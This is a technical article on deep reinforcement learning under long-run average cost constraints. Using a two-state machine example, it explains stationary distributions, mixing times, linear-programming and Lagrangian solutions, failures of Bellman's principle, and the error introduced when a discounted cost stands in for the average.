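# Enforcing long-run average cost constraints in deep reinforcement learning

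## Background: decision processes, cost averages and neural policies

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a numerical reward. Many tasks also assign each step a cost that must stay low. An average cost constraint requires the cost per step, averaged over a run that never ends, to be at or below a threshold. The agent tries to earn as much reward per step as it can within that limit. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the agent's decision rule, and the difficulty is training the network so that the average cost stays within the threshold.

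Limits on averages are common in engineering. US federal regulations, published online as the eCFR, cap the power a worker's body may absorb from radio equipment at 0.4 watts per kilogram, averaged over up to 6 minutes. As the test-equipment maker SPEAG explains, a transmitter can therefore briefly exceed the permitted average and compensate afterwards. Qualcomm (2026) dates its first prototypes of such power averaging to 2013–2015. For power plants, the eCFR's *Standards of Performance for Electric Utility Steam Generating Units* (2007) include a combined standard for nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide. In the wording that J. J. Keller reprints, compliance depends on a rolling average over 30 days of boiler operation, so one day above the limit is not in itself a breach.

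Queues are the textbook example of a system with average cost constraints. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Singh, Gupta and Shroff, 2020) describes a battery-powered radio that stores data packets in a buffer and sends them over an unreliable channel. Higher power makes a transmission more likely to succeed but drains the battery faster. The radio should use as little power as possible on average while keeping its mean queue length under a threshold, so it may do best to use high power only when the queue is long or the channel is good. Whoever sets the problem chooses which quantity is the reward and which is the cost. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai, 2024), a sensor much like this radio sends as many packets as it can while keeping its mean power under a cap.

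Regulators average costs over a window of fixed length, while the mathematical definition uses an infinitely long run. The two averages are close if the window is much longer than the time during which the starting condition matters, but they can differ greatly if the window is short.

### Decision processes and the machine example

The standard model for such tasks is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state-action pair, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after the agent acts. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs and a threshold for each.

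Keeping the cost separate from the reward lets a designer limit the cost directly. The alternative is to subtract the cost from the reward with a fixed weight. Yang, Yang and Shen (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Radio Resource Management*, do this when they train a controller that divides a radio network's capacity among three groups of users. Their reward is throughput minus four times the rate of late packets. The weight sets how much lateness counts against throughput, but it doesn't fix how many packets will be late, which an operator who has promised customers a certain delay needs to control.

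A policy π gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions, rewards and costs.

The example throughout is a machine with two states, Cool and Hot. The operator can run it fast or slow in Cool but has no choice in Hot, where the machine earns nothing until it has cooled.

| State | Action | Reward | Cost | Chance per step of changing state |
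|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | fast | 2 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Cool | slow | 1 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Hot | none | 0 | 1 | 0.002 |

The machine starts in Cool, and the threshold on average cost is 0.3. Only Hot carries a cost, which is 1, so the average cost is the share of time the machine spends Hot.

### Discounted sums and averages

To compare policies, we first need to summarize each trajectory as a single number. Aggarwal and colleagues list three ways to do this. If the process restarts periodically, as a video game does, we can add up the rewards in each episode. If it never restarts, we can sum discounted rewards or take the average reward over time.

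Discounting multiplies each later step once more by a discount factor γ, a number below 1:

r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

Discounting keeps the sum finite however long the run, and a natural way to interpret it is as money losing value through inflation. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, the time scale over which later rewards still count, in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, and a cost 500 steps ahead has less than 1% of the weight of a cost now. Multiplying the discounted sum by (1 − γ) puts it on the same scale as an average per step.

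The average treats every step alike. For the cost of a policy π it is

J_c(π) = lim (1/T) · E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{T−1}] as T → ∞,

where E stands for the expected value over all trajectories that the policy could produce. J_r(π) is the same quantity for the reward. (The limit can fail to exist for some odd policies, and then a limsup, the largest value to which the averages keep returning, takes its place.)

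In a well-behaved process there is a quicker way to the average than following a trajectory for ever. Under a fixed policy the share of time spent in each state settles down, and these long-run shares form the stationary distribution, d_π. Weight the cost in each state by its share, add up, and the result is J_c(π). For the machine the shares come from a balance. In the long run it must go from Cool to Hot as often as it goes back, so if a is the chance per step of overheating, b the chance of cooling and h the share of time in Hot, then

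(1 − h)·a = h·b, which gives h = a/(a + b).

Under the policy "always fast", the chances of entering and leaving Hot are both 0.002, so the machine is Hot for 0.002/(0.002 + 0.002) = 0.5 of the time. Its average cost is 0.5 and its average reward is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 a step. Under "always slow", the share of time in Hot falls to 0.0005/(0.0005 + 0.002) = 0.2, so the average cost falls to 0.2 and the average reward to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. "Always fast" earns more but breaks the threshold of 0.3. A policy is feasible if its average cost is at or under the threshold, so "always slow" is feasible, with a cost 0.1 below the threshold.

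### How long the starting state matters

None of these shares is visible early on. A machine that starts in Cool has had no time to overheat, and its chance of being Hot after t steps is

h · (1 − (1 − a − b)^t).

Under the always-fast policy, the bracketed factor 1 − a − b is 0.996, so the distance from the long-run share shrinks by 0.4% each step. After 1/(a + b) = 250 steps, it is about 37% of its starting value. Under the always-slow policy, the same reduction takes 400 steps.

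A short trial can underestimate a policy's long-run average cost enough to pass a policy that violates the constraint. When the always-fast policy starts from Cool, its expected average cost over the first 250 steps is 0.18, well under the threshold. The average rises to 0.38 over 1,000 steps and 0.49 over 10,000, approaching the true value of 0.5, which is well above the threshold.

The mixing time is the number of steps after which the starting state hardly matters. Papers define it differently, so their figures can't be compared without checking the definitions. For the machine, the most convenient measure is 1/(a + b), which gives 250 steps for always fast and 400 for always slow. In a two-state process this is also Kemeny's constant, which appears in bounds on policy updates. *Learning General Parameterized Policies for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDPs* (Bai, Mondal and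 Aggarwal, 2024) defines the mixing time as the first step at which the distribution over states is within 1/4 of the stationary one from every start. If distance is the difference in the probability of being Hot, this definition gives 173 steps for always fast and 465 for always slow. Singh and colleagues use the term for the longest expected time to get from one state to another under any policy. For the machine that is 2,000 steps, the average wait for a slow-running machine to overheat.

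### How a neural policy learns

With two states and known probabilities, the problem can be solved by arithmetic, without learning. Larger problems can be solved the same way. Golabi, Kulkarni and Way (1982) built a model of road wear for Arizona's 7,400 miles of highway, and report in *A Statewide Pavement Management System* that it saved the state 14 million dollars in its first year. According to *20/30 Hindsight*, a later account of the system, it used a Markov process to model how the pavement deteriorated and linear programming to find the cheapest way to keep the network at set standards.

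That approach doesn't work when the transition probabilities are unknown or there are too many states to list. The controller that Yang and colleagues train observes five measurements for each of its three groups of users. Most of these fifteen numbers vary continuously, so no table can hold an entry for every combination. A neural network can take the measurements as input and output the probabilities of the actions, in effect interpolating between combinations. This network is called the actor. Its weights, θ, determine the policy, and training adjusts them.

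Most methods in this area repeatedly run the current actor for a while, in a simulator or on the real system, store the trajectories, and use them to fit a second network, the critic, which estimates the value of each state. In discounted problems, this value is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state on. Without discounting, the sum over an unending run would usually be infinite, so for averages the critic estimates the bias function, which is the total by which rewards from a given state on exceed the long-run average. A constrained problem also needs a critic for the cost.

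In the machine example, such a critic has to learn how much the starting state changes the total cost and reward. Suppose that the current policy is always fast, and compare a machine that starts Hot with one that starts Cool. Their probabilities of being Hot differ by 1 at first, and this difference is multiplied by 0.996 each step. Its sum is therefore finite even over an infinite run: 1 + 0.996 + 0.996² + … = 250. Starting Hot thus adds 250 to the expected total cost and, because each step in Hot also forgoes a reward of 2, reduces the expected total reward by 500.

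The program computes advantages from the critic's estimates. An action's advantage is how much better or worse it is to take that action once and then return to the usual policy, compared with following the usual policy throughout. Suppose the operator runs slow for one step in Cool and fast from then on. The slow step gives 1 less immediate reward, but it lowers the chance of overheating by 0.0015. Avoiding overheating is worth 500 in reward, so this adds back 0.0015 × 500 = 0.75, and the reward advantage of slow is −1 + 0.75 = −0.25. Avoiding overheating also saves 250 in cost, so the cost advantage of slow is −0.0015 × 250 = −0.375, where the negative sign means that slow reduces cost.

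The last part of the loop moves the weights. Bai and colleagues state the rule for averages, a form of the policy gradient theorem:

∇J(θ) = E[A(s, a) · ∇ log π_θ(a|s)],

with the states s drawn from the stationary distribution, the actions a from the policy, and A for the advantage. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in the space of weights along which a quantity rises fastest. In words: change the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and actions with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A small step in that direction completes the loop, and the actor goes out to collect new trajectories, since the old ones describe a policy that no longer exists.

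For the machine, the two advantages favor opposite changes to the policy. A step that follows the reward alone makes slow running rarer, while one that lowers the cost makes it more frequent. A constrained method has to weight the two advantages, and it has to work from estimates of them. The estimates are rough here because a thousand steps of fast running in Cool cause only two overheatings.

### TRPO, PPO and CPO

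A policy-gradient step that is slightly too long can wreck a policy that took days to train. John Schulman and colleagues introduced Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) in 2015. It picks the update with the highest estimated advantage among those that keep the new policy close to the old one, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In 2017, Schulman and colleagues published Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which replaces the explicit limit with a clipped objective, so that pushing an action's probability far from its old value brings no further gain. Joshua Achiam and colleagues published Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) the same year. It extends TRPO by looking for an update that also keeps the estimated cost under the threshold.

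The three groups built these methods for discounted sums, including for CPO's cost. Researchers adapted them to averages later, and Yang and colleagues (2025) call the extension of PPO recent. Many practitioners still train on a discounted sum and then judge the result by its average. *Restless Bandits with Individual Penalty Constraints* (2026) describes discount factors close to one as common for problems of this kind, trains with 0.99, and reports long-run reward and constraint violation. A factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, but the machine's starting state still matters noticeably for 250 to 400 steps.

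## Stating the constraint and solving a small case exactly

Always running the machine slow gives an average cost of 0.2, and always running it fast gives 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, the best policy presumably runs it fast just often enough to raise the average cost to 0.3. We can find this policy exactly because there are only two states and the probabilities are known. First we need a definition of "an average cost at or under 0.3" that works for every policy, including one that changes over time, as every policy does during training.

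### When the running average never settles

The running average of a cost has no limit if the cost switches on and off in blocks, each twice as long as the one before: on for 1 step, off for 2, on for 4, off for 8, and so on. At the end of each "off" block the average is exactly 1/3. At the end of successive "on" blocks it is 1, 5/7, 21/31 and so on, falling toward 2/3. The average keeps swinging between 1/3 and about 2/3 because each block is longer than all the earlier blocks combined.

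Whether this cost meets a threshold of 0.5 depends on which end of the swing we count. The liminf is the lowest value to which the averages keep returning, here 1/3, and by that measure the cost passes. The limsup is the highest such value, here 2/3, and by that measure it fails. The usual definition takes the limsup. A policy π is feasible if

J_c(π) = limsup (1/T) · E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{T−1}] ≤ l as T → ∞,

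where l is the threshold. This means that for any margin, however small, there is a time after which the expected average never again exceeds the threshold by more than that margin. With a liminf, the average would only have to come down to the threshold every so often.

Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, use a limsup for cost and a liminf for reward, so both are measured at their worst. The opposite choice could make a policy look better than it is. Suppose the operator alternates between running the machine fast and slow, in blocks that each last twice as long as the one before. Once the blocks are much longer than the mixing time, the average cost swings between 0.3 and 0.4 and the average reward between 0.867 and 0.933, and the two rise and fall together. Taking the lowest cost and the highest reward would credit the operator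 with a reward of 0.933 at a cost of 0.3, which the exact solution below rules out for any policy.

With finitely many states and actions, the choice between liminf and limsup makes no difference for a stationary policy, one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Yu, Baek and Lee note in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) that the long-run averages of such a policy converge. Chen, Jain and Luo use a liminf for cost as well as reward in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* (2022), but this doesn't change the constraint because they define the averages only for stationary policies.

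All these versions ignore the beginning of the run. A finite burst of cost adds a fixed amount to the total, so its contribution to the average shrinks to zero as T grows. Suppose each of a run's first million steps has a cost of 1 and every later step has a cost of 0.2. The running average drops below 0.3 after 8 million steps, and the long-run average is exactly 0.2. Costs can even continue forever if they become rare enough. An agent that incurs a cost of 1 only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has a total cost of about √T after T steps, so its long-run average cost is zero and it satisfies even a threshold of 0.

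Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, study goals with the same property, stated in logic instead of numbers: adding a finite beginning to a run doesn't change whether it satisfies them. They consider such goals a natural fit for tasks that never restart. That is reasonable for a queue or a power budget, where later good behavior really does make up for a bad start. It is a poor fit for harm that nobody can undo. An average cost constraint does not stop a robot from breaking something in its first hour, and it puts no bound on the damage done during training. A designer who cares about either needs a second constraint. (A discounted sum has the opposite bias, giving the beginning the most weight.)

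### Expected cost and the cost of a single run

The definition uses an expected value, which can differ greatly from the average cost of the single run that an operator with one machine sees. Suppose a plant earns 1 and costs 1 per step while it runs, and earns and costs nothing once it is permanently shut down. On the first day, the operator tosses a coin to decide whether to shut the plant or leave it running forever. The expected average cost is 0.5, which meets a threshold of 0.5, but the actual average cost is 0 in half of the runs and 1 in the other half.

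A per-run constraint, or sample-path constraint, rules this out by requiring that the average along the run itself be at or under the threshold with probability one. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* compares the two requirements and finds them equivalent for some classes of process, though the feasible and optimal policies differ in many nontrivial problems. The policies differ for the plant, because the per-run constraint forces the operator to shut it down and earn nothing, while the coin toss earns 0.5 on average. The right constraint depends on who bears the cost. For a company with a thousand such plants and one shared emissions budget, the expected average describes the total well, but the neighbors of any one plant would want the per-run constraint.

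Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call a reward process ergodic if the average over many runs at one moment equals the average over time along one run. (The word has a related but stricter meaning for decision processes, given below.) In one of their examples, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% chance per trip that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The expected reward per trip is higher on the direct route, at about 89 points versus 80, but a robot that always takes it will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

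This example shows a problem with short-term averages more than with expectations. Every run on the direct route ends in the destroyed state, so the route's long-run average reward is 0, both in expectation and along almost every run. The safe route indefinitely earns 80 points every 20 steps, or 4 per step. Both kinds of long-run average correctly rank the safe route higher. The plant is a harder case because its expected average and single-run average differ even over an infinite horizon.

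### How the process's structure matters

The robot and the plant differ in where a run can get stuck. A recurrent set is a group of states that a process keeps revisiting and never leaves once it enters. Under the direct-route policy, the robot has one recurrent set, and every run ends up there. If the operator never intervenes, the plant has two, "running" and "shut". Researchers classify decision processes by how many recurrent sets their policies can have and by whether some policy can move the process between them.

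| Class | Defining property | Can a stationary policy's average depend on the start? | Are stationary policies enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Every policy visits all states for ever | No | Yes |
| Unichain | Every policy has one recurrent set | No | Yes |
| Weakly communicating | Some policy leads from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good | Yes | They get as close to the best value as we like, but may not reach it |
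| Multichain, in general | Some policies have several recurrent sets | Yes, and so can the best achievable average | Not always |

Every ergodic process is unichain, and every unichain process is weakly communicating. A communicating process is a weakly communicating one with no states that are transient under every policy. Some policies in a communicating process can still have several recurrent sets, because the operator may never use the routes between them. The formal definition of "ergodic" also excludes policies that cycle through the states with a fixed period. The machine is ergodic because it keeps overheating and cooling forever under every policy.

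In an ergodic or unichain process, the expected and per-run averages agree for every stationary policy. Baumann and colleagues prove this for unichain processes without fixed cycles, where the distribution over states approaches the stationary distribution from any starting state. So a stationary policy for the machine with an expected average cost of 0.3 also has an average cost of 0.3 along almost every run.

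Weakly communicating processes bring a new difficulty, because they may have no best stationary policy. Yu and colleagues give a two-state example, restated here with rooms and costs. At each step the agent stays in its room or moves to the other one. It earns 1 for staying in room 2 and nothing otherwise. Every step costs 1 except staying in room 1, which costs 0. The threshold on average cost is 0.5, and the agent starts in room 1. Ideally it would spend half its time in each room without spending steps on moving, for an average reward of 0.5. A stationary policy can only approach this. If the agent leaves room 1 with a small probability ε per step, and leaves room 2 just often enough to keep the average cost at 0.5, its average reward is 0.5 − ε/(1 − ε). That is 0.490 for ε = 0.01 and 0.499 for ε = 0.001. But at ε = 0 the agent never leaves room 1 and earns nothing, so no stationary policy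 reaches 0.5.

A policy that changes with time does reach 0.5. *On the Empirical State-Action Frequencies in Markov Decision Processes Under General Policies* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2005) gives the example that Yu and colleagues adapt. The agent stays in each room for a block of steps, and each block is one step longer than the last. Moves between rooms become rarer, but unlike the doubling blocks, each new block is small compared with the run so far, so the averages settle.

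In a general multichain process, the best feasible stationary policy can earn much less than the best feasible policy overall. In the plant example with a threshold of 0.5, a stationary policy shuts the plant with some fixed probability per step. If that probability is above zero, the plant eventually shuts and the average reward is 0. If it is zero, the average cost is 1, which breaks the threshold. The best feasible stationary policy therefore earns 0, while the single coin toss earns 0.5. *Achieving Target State-Action Frequencies in Multichain Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* shows that an agent can hit any achievable set of long-run frequencies by following one stationary policy, then switching to a second at a random time. The coin toss fits this pattern, with the switch coming either at once or never. For a per-run constraint, however, *Multichain Markov Decision Processes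 with a Sample Path Constraint* proves that whenever some policy meets the constraint, a stationary policy comes within any chosen distance of the best reward.

Deep learning methods usually assume the easier cases in the table. *ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2024), which introduces a trust-region method for average costs, assumes that the process is ergodic and uses plain limits throughout. A neural policy typically gives every action positive probability, and if the process is communicating, this alone guarantees a single recurrent set. But the guarantee can be of little use in practice. In the two rooms with ε = 0.001, the agent spends about a thousand steps in one room before it sees the other, so a run of a few hundred steps looks just like a run in a multichain process.

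### The linear program

Finding the best policy directly is awkward because the averages are not linear in the action probabilities. If the operator picks fast with probability p whenever the machine is Cool, the average cost is (1 + 3p)/(5 + 3p). With many states, such ratios become unmanageable.

The standard way around this is to change the unknowns. The occupation measure q(s, a) is the long-run share of time in which the process is in state s and the agent takes action a. The average reward is the sum of r(s, a) · q(s, a) over all pairs, and the average cost is the same sum with c in place of r. Both are linear in q. Finding the best policy then becomes a linear program, a type of problem for which standard software handles very large cases:

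maximize Σ r(s, a) · q(s, a), subject to

- flow balance: for every state s′, Σ_a q(s′, a) = Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s, a) · q(s, a);
- normalization: all the q(s, a) add up to 1, and none is negative;
- cost: Σ c(s, a) · q(s, a) ≤ l.

Flow balance requires the process to enter each state as often as it leaves. The background section used this condition to find the machine's long-run shares, and here it applies to every state. P(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. A second cost would add one more constraint.

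Agnihotri and colleagues trace the constrained model to Manne (1960), Hordijk and Kallenberg (1979) and Altman (1999). Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the usual reference for the theory. Yu and colleagues cite his theorem that, for unichain processes, the occupation measures of stationary policies are exactly the points that satisfy flow balance and normalization, so every solution of the linear program corresponds to a stationary policy.

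To turn a solution back into a policy, divide each state's shares by their total:

π(a|s) = q(s, a) / Σ_b q(s, b).

Singh and colleagues state that, in the unichain case, this policy is the best even among policies that use the whole history of the run, and that its averages are the same from every starting state. A cleverer schedule also has little room to do better in a long but finite run. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that, under any policy, the probability that the observed frequencies lie more than a given distance outside the region falls exponentially with the length of the run.

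Outside the unichain class, dividing by the totals can give a policy that doesn't achieve the linear program's value. For the two rooms, the linear program gives the correct value, 0.5, with half the time spent staying in room 1 and half staying in room 2. Dividing by the totals gives the policy "always stay", so an agent that starts in room 1 remains there and earns nothing. Yu and colleagues show that this problem affects only some points on the boundary of the region, so in a weakly communicating process the linear program still gives the correct best value, even if no stationary policy attains it.

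In general multichain processes, solutions and policies correspond even less closely. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020) credits Kallenberg (1983) with showing that, under constraints on long-run frequencies, the linear program's feasible solutions no longer correspond one to one with stationary policies. An early paper, *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, handles such processes with Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition, which splits the program into smaller linked ones.

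### The machine solved

For the machine there are three unknowns: f, the share of time Cool and running fast; s, the share Cool and running slow; and h, the share Hot. The linear program is to maximize 2f + s subject to

0.002·f + 0.0005·s = 0.002·h,
f + s + h = 1,
h ≤ 0.3.

Running fast more often raises both the reward and the time spent Hot, so the best policy spends as much time Hot as the constraint allows, and h = 0.3. That leaves f + s = 0.7. Multiplying the flow equation by 2,000 gives 4f + s = 4h = 1.2. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 3f = 0.5, so f = 1/6 and s = 8/15. The average reward is 2/6 + 8/15 = 13/15, or about 0.867.

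The machine is Cool for 0.7 of the time and runs fast for 1/6 of the time, so in Cool the operator should choose fast with probability (1/6)/0.7 = 5/21, or about 0.238.

There is another way to get the same answer. Spending one third of the time under "always fast" and two thirds under "always slow" costs 0.5/3 + 0.4/3 = 0.3 and earns 1/3 + 1.6/3 = 13/15. The optimal occupation measure is exactly this mix. It is tempting to conclude that the operator should therefore choose fast in Cool with probability 1/3, but that breaks the threshold:

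| Policy | Probability of fast in Cool | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Optimal | 5/21 | 0.300 | 0.867 |
| Fast one time in three | 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.889 |
| Always fast | 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

The two fractions differ because the two policies spend different amounts of time in Cool. The machine is Cool for half of the time under "always fast" and for four fifths under "always slow". If it follows the first policy for a third of the time, it spends 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 of all time Cool and running fast. If it follows the second for the other two thirds, it spends 2/3 × 4/5 = 8/15 of all time Cool and running slow. Fast running therefore makes up only (1/6) / (1/6 + 8/15) = 5/21 of the time in Cool. Beutler and Ross warn in a footnote that mixing two policies step by step doesn't mix their long-run distributions in the same proportion.

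The operator could also create the one-third mix by tossing a weighted coin once at the start, then running the machine fast forever with probability 1/3 and slow forever otherwise. The expected average cost is again 0.3. But a third of runs have an average cost of 0.5 and the rest 0.2, so this policy violates a per-run constraint even though the machine is ergodic. Expected and per-run averages match for stationary policies, but this policy isn't stationary because its actions always depend on the initial toss.

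Without a constraint, some deterministic policy is always optimal. Here the optimal policy has to randomize, because neither deterministic policy has an average cost of exactly 0.3. Beutler and Ross report that when there is one constraint and every policy can reach some common state, there is an optimal policy that randomizes between two actions in at most one state and is deterministic everywhere else.

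### The multiplier 2/3

The same answer follows from putting a price on cost. Choose a multiplier λ ≥ 0, charge λ per unit of average cost, and credit the policy for the part of the threshold it doesn't use:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − l).

This is the Lagrangian. For each multiplier λ ≥ 0, let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches. A feasible policy has J_c(π) ≤ l, so the bracket is zero or negative and L is at least the policy's reward. D(λ) is therefore never below the best feasible reward. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes D(λ). Strong duality holds if that minimum equals the best feasible reward.

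For the machine, L is 1 − 0.2λ under "always fast" and 0.8 + 0.1λ under "always slow". Every other stationary policy has an occupation measure that is a mix of theirs, and L is linear in the occupation measure, so no other policy can beat the better of the two. D(λ) is therefore the larger of the two expressions. The first falls as λ rises and the second grows, so D is smallest where they cross, at λ = 2/3, where both equal 13/15. This matches the value from the linear program, so strong duality holds.

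With a multiplier of 2/3, fast, slow and every mix of them tie. The reward minus 2/3 of the cost is 0.667 in each row of the table above. The advantages in the background section give the same multiplier. One slow step under "always fast" reduces reward by 0.25 and cost by 0.375, and 0.25/0.375 = 2/3.

The multiplier is also the rate at which the best average reward increases with the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.31 would increase that reward by 0.01 × 2/3, or about 0.0067. This rate applies for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the multiplier drops to zero because the operator can always run fast.

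The tie means that the right multiplier alone doesn't determine the right policy. Beutler and Ross show that as the multiplier rises, the cost of the best policy never increases, but it may fall in jumps. For the machine, the cost is 0.5 at any multiplier below 2/3 and 0.2 at any multiplier above. No multiplier leads to a deterministic policy with a cost of 0.3. Beutler and Ross take one policy from each side of the jump, choose between them at random at every step, and adjust the probability until the cost equals the threshold. Algorithms that learn the multiplier by trial and error tend to jump back and forth across this gap.

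Many of the proofs for multiplier methods also need the Slater condition, which requires some policy to be strictly under the threshold. "Always slow" satisfies it, with 0.1 to spare. The condition is useful because it bounds the multiplier. Strong duality makes D(λ*) equal to 13/15 at the optimal multiplier λ*. The value of "always slow" at λ* can't exceed this, so 0.8 + 0.1·λ* ≤ 13/15, which gives λ* ≤ 2/3. The bound is exact here because "always slow" is one of the policies tied for the maximum at λ*. In practice the best reward isn't known in advance, so Yu and colleagues use only the range of the rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then λ* is at most 1 divided by the slack, which is a very loose bound when the threshold is tight. The machine's rewards go up to 2, so the same argument gives 2/0.1 = 20, thirty times the true value.

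Without slack, the multiplier may have no upper bound. If the threshold were 0.2, only "always slow" would be feasible, and it would maximize the Lagrangian for every λ from 2/3 upward. If the threshold were 0.19, no policy would be feasible, D(λ) would keep falling as λ rose, and an algorithm minimizing it would raise λ without end. Beutler and Ross point out that with a continuum of actions, a policy can just meet the threshold even though no finite multiplier leads to it.

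Strong duality doesn't need the Slater condition in the tabular case, where there are finitely many states and actions and the operator can set the action probabilities in each state separately. For unichain processes, it follows from the duality theorem for linear programs. Yu and colleagues extend it to weakly communicating processes, requiring only that some policy be feasible. They call the multichain case unclear for stationary policies, and strong duality can fail there, as it does for the plant. With a threshold of 0.5, L is 1 − λ/2 if the plant runs forever and λ/2 if it ever shuts. The larger of these is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 0.5. A multiplier method restricted to stationary policies would therefore aim for a reward of 0.5, but the best feasible stationary policy earns 0.

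### In what sense Bellman's principle fails

Most algorithms for unconstrained decision processes rely on Bellman's principle of optimality: a policy optimal from the starting state is also optimal from every state it later reaches. This lets a program work out the best action in each state without considering how the process got there. The principle fails for some constrained processes. Agnihotri and colleagues write that constrained processes don't satisfy it and that methods based on it therefore can't be developed for them, but this second claim is too strong.

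The best-known counterexample comes from Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996). *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) works through its numbers. From a starting state x, the process goes with probability 1/2 to a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever the operator does. Otherwise it goes to a state y, where the operator chooses between actions a and b. Action a leads to a region where the operator earns $10 per step. Action b leads to a region where the operator earns $20 per step, but the process spends 10% of its time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states must be at most 12.5%.

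From x, choosing b at y gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, which exceeds the threshold, so the operator must plan to choose a. But starting from y, b gives only 10%, well within the threshold, and earns twice the reward. The policy that is optimal from x is therefore not optimal from y. An operator who solves the problem again at y with the original threshold will switch to b, and the plan as a whole will break the constraint.

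Chong and colleagues restore a form of the principle by changing the threshold during the run. Runs that land in the first region spend 20% of their time in bad states, so the threshold at y must drop to 5% to keep the average at 12.5% (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5%). Action a is optimal under this tighter threshold. They concede that the result still looks odd, since an operator at y knows that the first region is out of reach but must still compensate for the bad states there. Haviv prefers a per-run constraint, which removes the inconsistency. In this example, however, no policy starting from x satisfies a per-run threshold of 12.5%, because half of all runs spend 20% of their time in bad states regardless of what the operator does.

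This kind of failure requires the process to have regions that it can't leave once it enters. In a unichain process, every starting state has the same long-run average under a given stationary policy, so nothing can permanently use up the allowance. The machine's optimal policy from Cool is also optimal from Hot.

A smaller problem remains in the unichain case: when two actions tie, the Bellman equation doesn't determine how often to choose each. Chong and colleagues show that an ordinary Bellman equation, applied to the reward minus λ times the cost, is enough to prove a policy optimal, provided that the policy also meets the threshold and that λ is zero if the policy leaves any allowance unused. For the machine at λ = 2/3, being Hot instead of Cool is worth 667 less: 500 in lost reward, plus 2/3 of the 250 in extra cost. A fast step in Cool earns 2 and has a 0.002 chance of incurring this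 loss, which leaves 2 − 1.333 = 0.667. A slow step earns 1 and has a 0.0005 chance, which leaves 1 − 0.333 = 0.667. Because the two are equal, the Bellman equation holds for any probability of choosing fast, and the cost constraint sets that probability to 5/21. Beutler and Ross's method likewise solves ordinary Bellman equations at one value of λ after another, then uses the threshold to set the probability of choosing each action.

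## What goes wrong when a discounted sum stands in for the average

In the exact solution, the operator runs the machine fast with probability 5/21 whenever it is Cool, which brings the average cost to 0.3. Most deep reinforcement learning software would look for a different policy, because it measures cost by a discounted sum. The usual substitute for the average cost constraint is

(1 − γ) · E[c₀ + γ·c₁ + γ²·c₂ + …] ≤ l.

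The left side is the normalized discounted cost. It is on the same scale as the average, but keeping the same threshold can be a mistake.

### The machine under a discounted constraint

Write v_C for the normalized discounted cost from Cool and v_H for the one from Hot. With a as the chance per step of overheating and b the chance of cooling, one step of the process gives

v_C = γ·[(1 − a)·v_C + a·v_H],
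v_H = (1 − γ) + γ·[b·v_C + (1 − b)·v_H].

Subtracting the first line from the second gives v_H − v_C = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ + γ(a + b)). Putting this back into the first line gives

v_C = γa/(1 − γ + γ(a + b)).

As γ approaches 1, this approaches the average cost, a/(a + b), but at γ = 0.99 it is still far from it. For always fast, it equals 0.00198/0.01396, or about 0.142, so the policy easily meets a threshold of 0.3 even though its average cost is 0.5. A machine that starts Cool typically runs for 500 steps before it first overheats, which is five times the effective horizon.

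Running fast more often raises both the discounted reward and the discounted cost, so the best policy under the discounted constraint runs fast as often as that constraint allows. The table shows the long-run average cost of such a policy.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Discounted cost of always fast, from Cool | Probability of fast in the discounted optimum | True average cost of that optimum |
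|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.142 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.400 | 0.524 | 0.391 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.488 | 0.267 | 0.310 |
| None (average) | – | 0.500 | 0.238 | 0.300 |

Below γ ≈ 0.9973, the constraint has no effect because even the always-fast policy satisfies it. Above that value, the violation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − γ. Keeping the true average cost within 0.001 of the threshold requires an effective horizon of about 105,000 steps, several hundred times the machine's mixing time.

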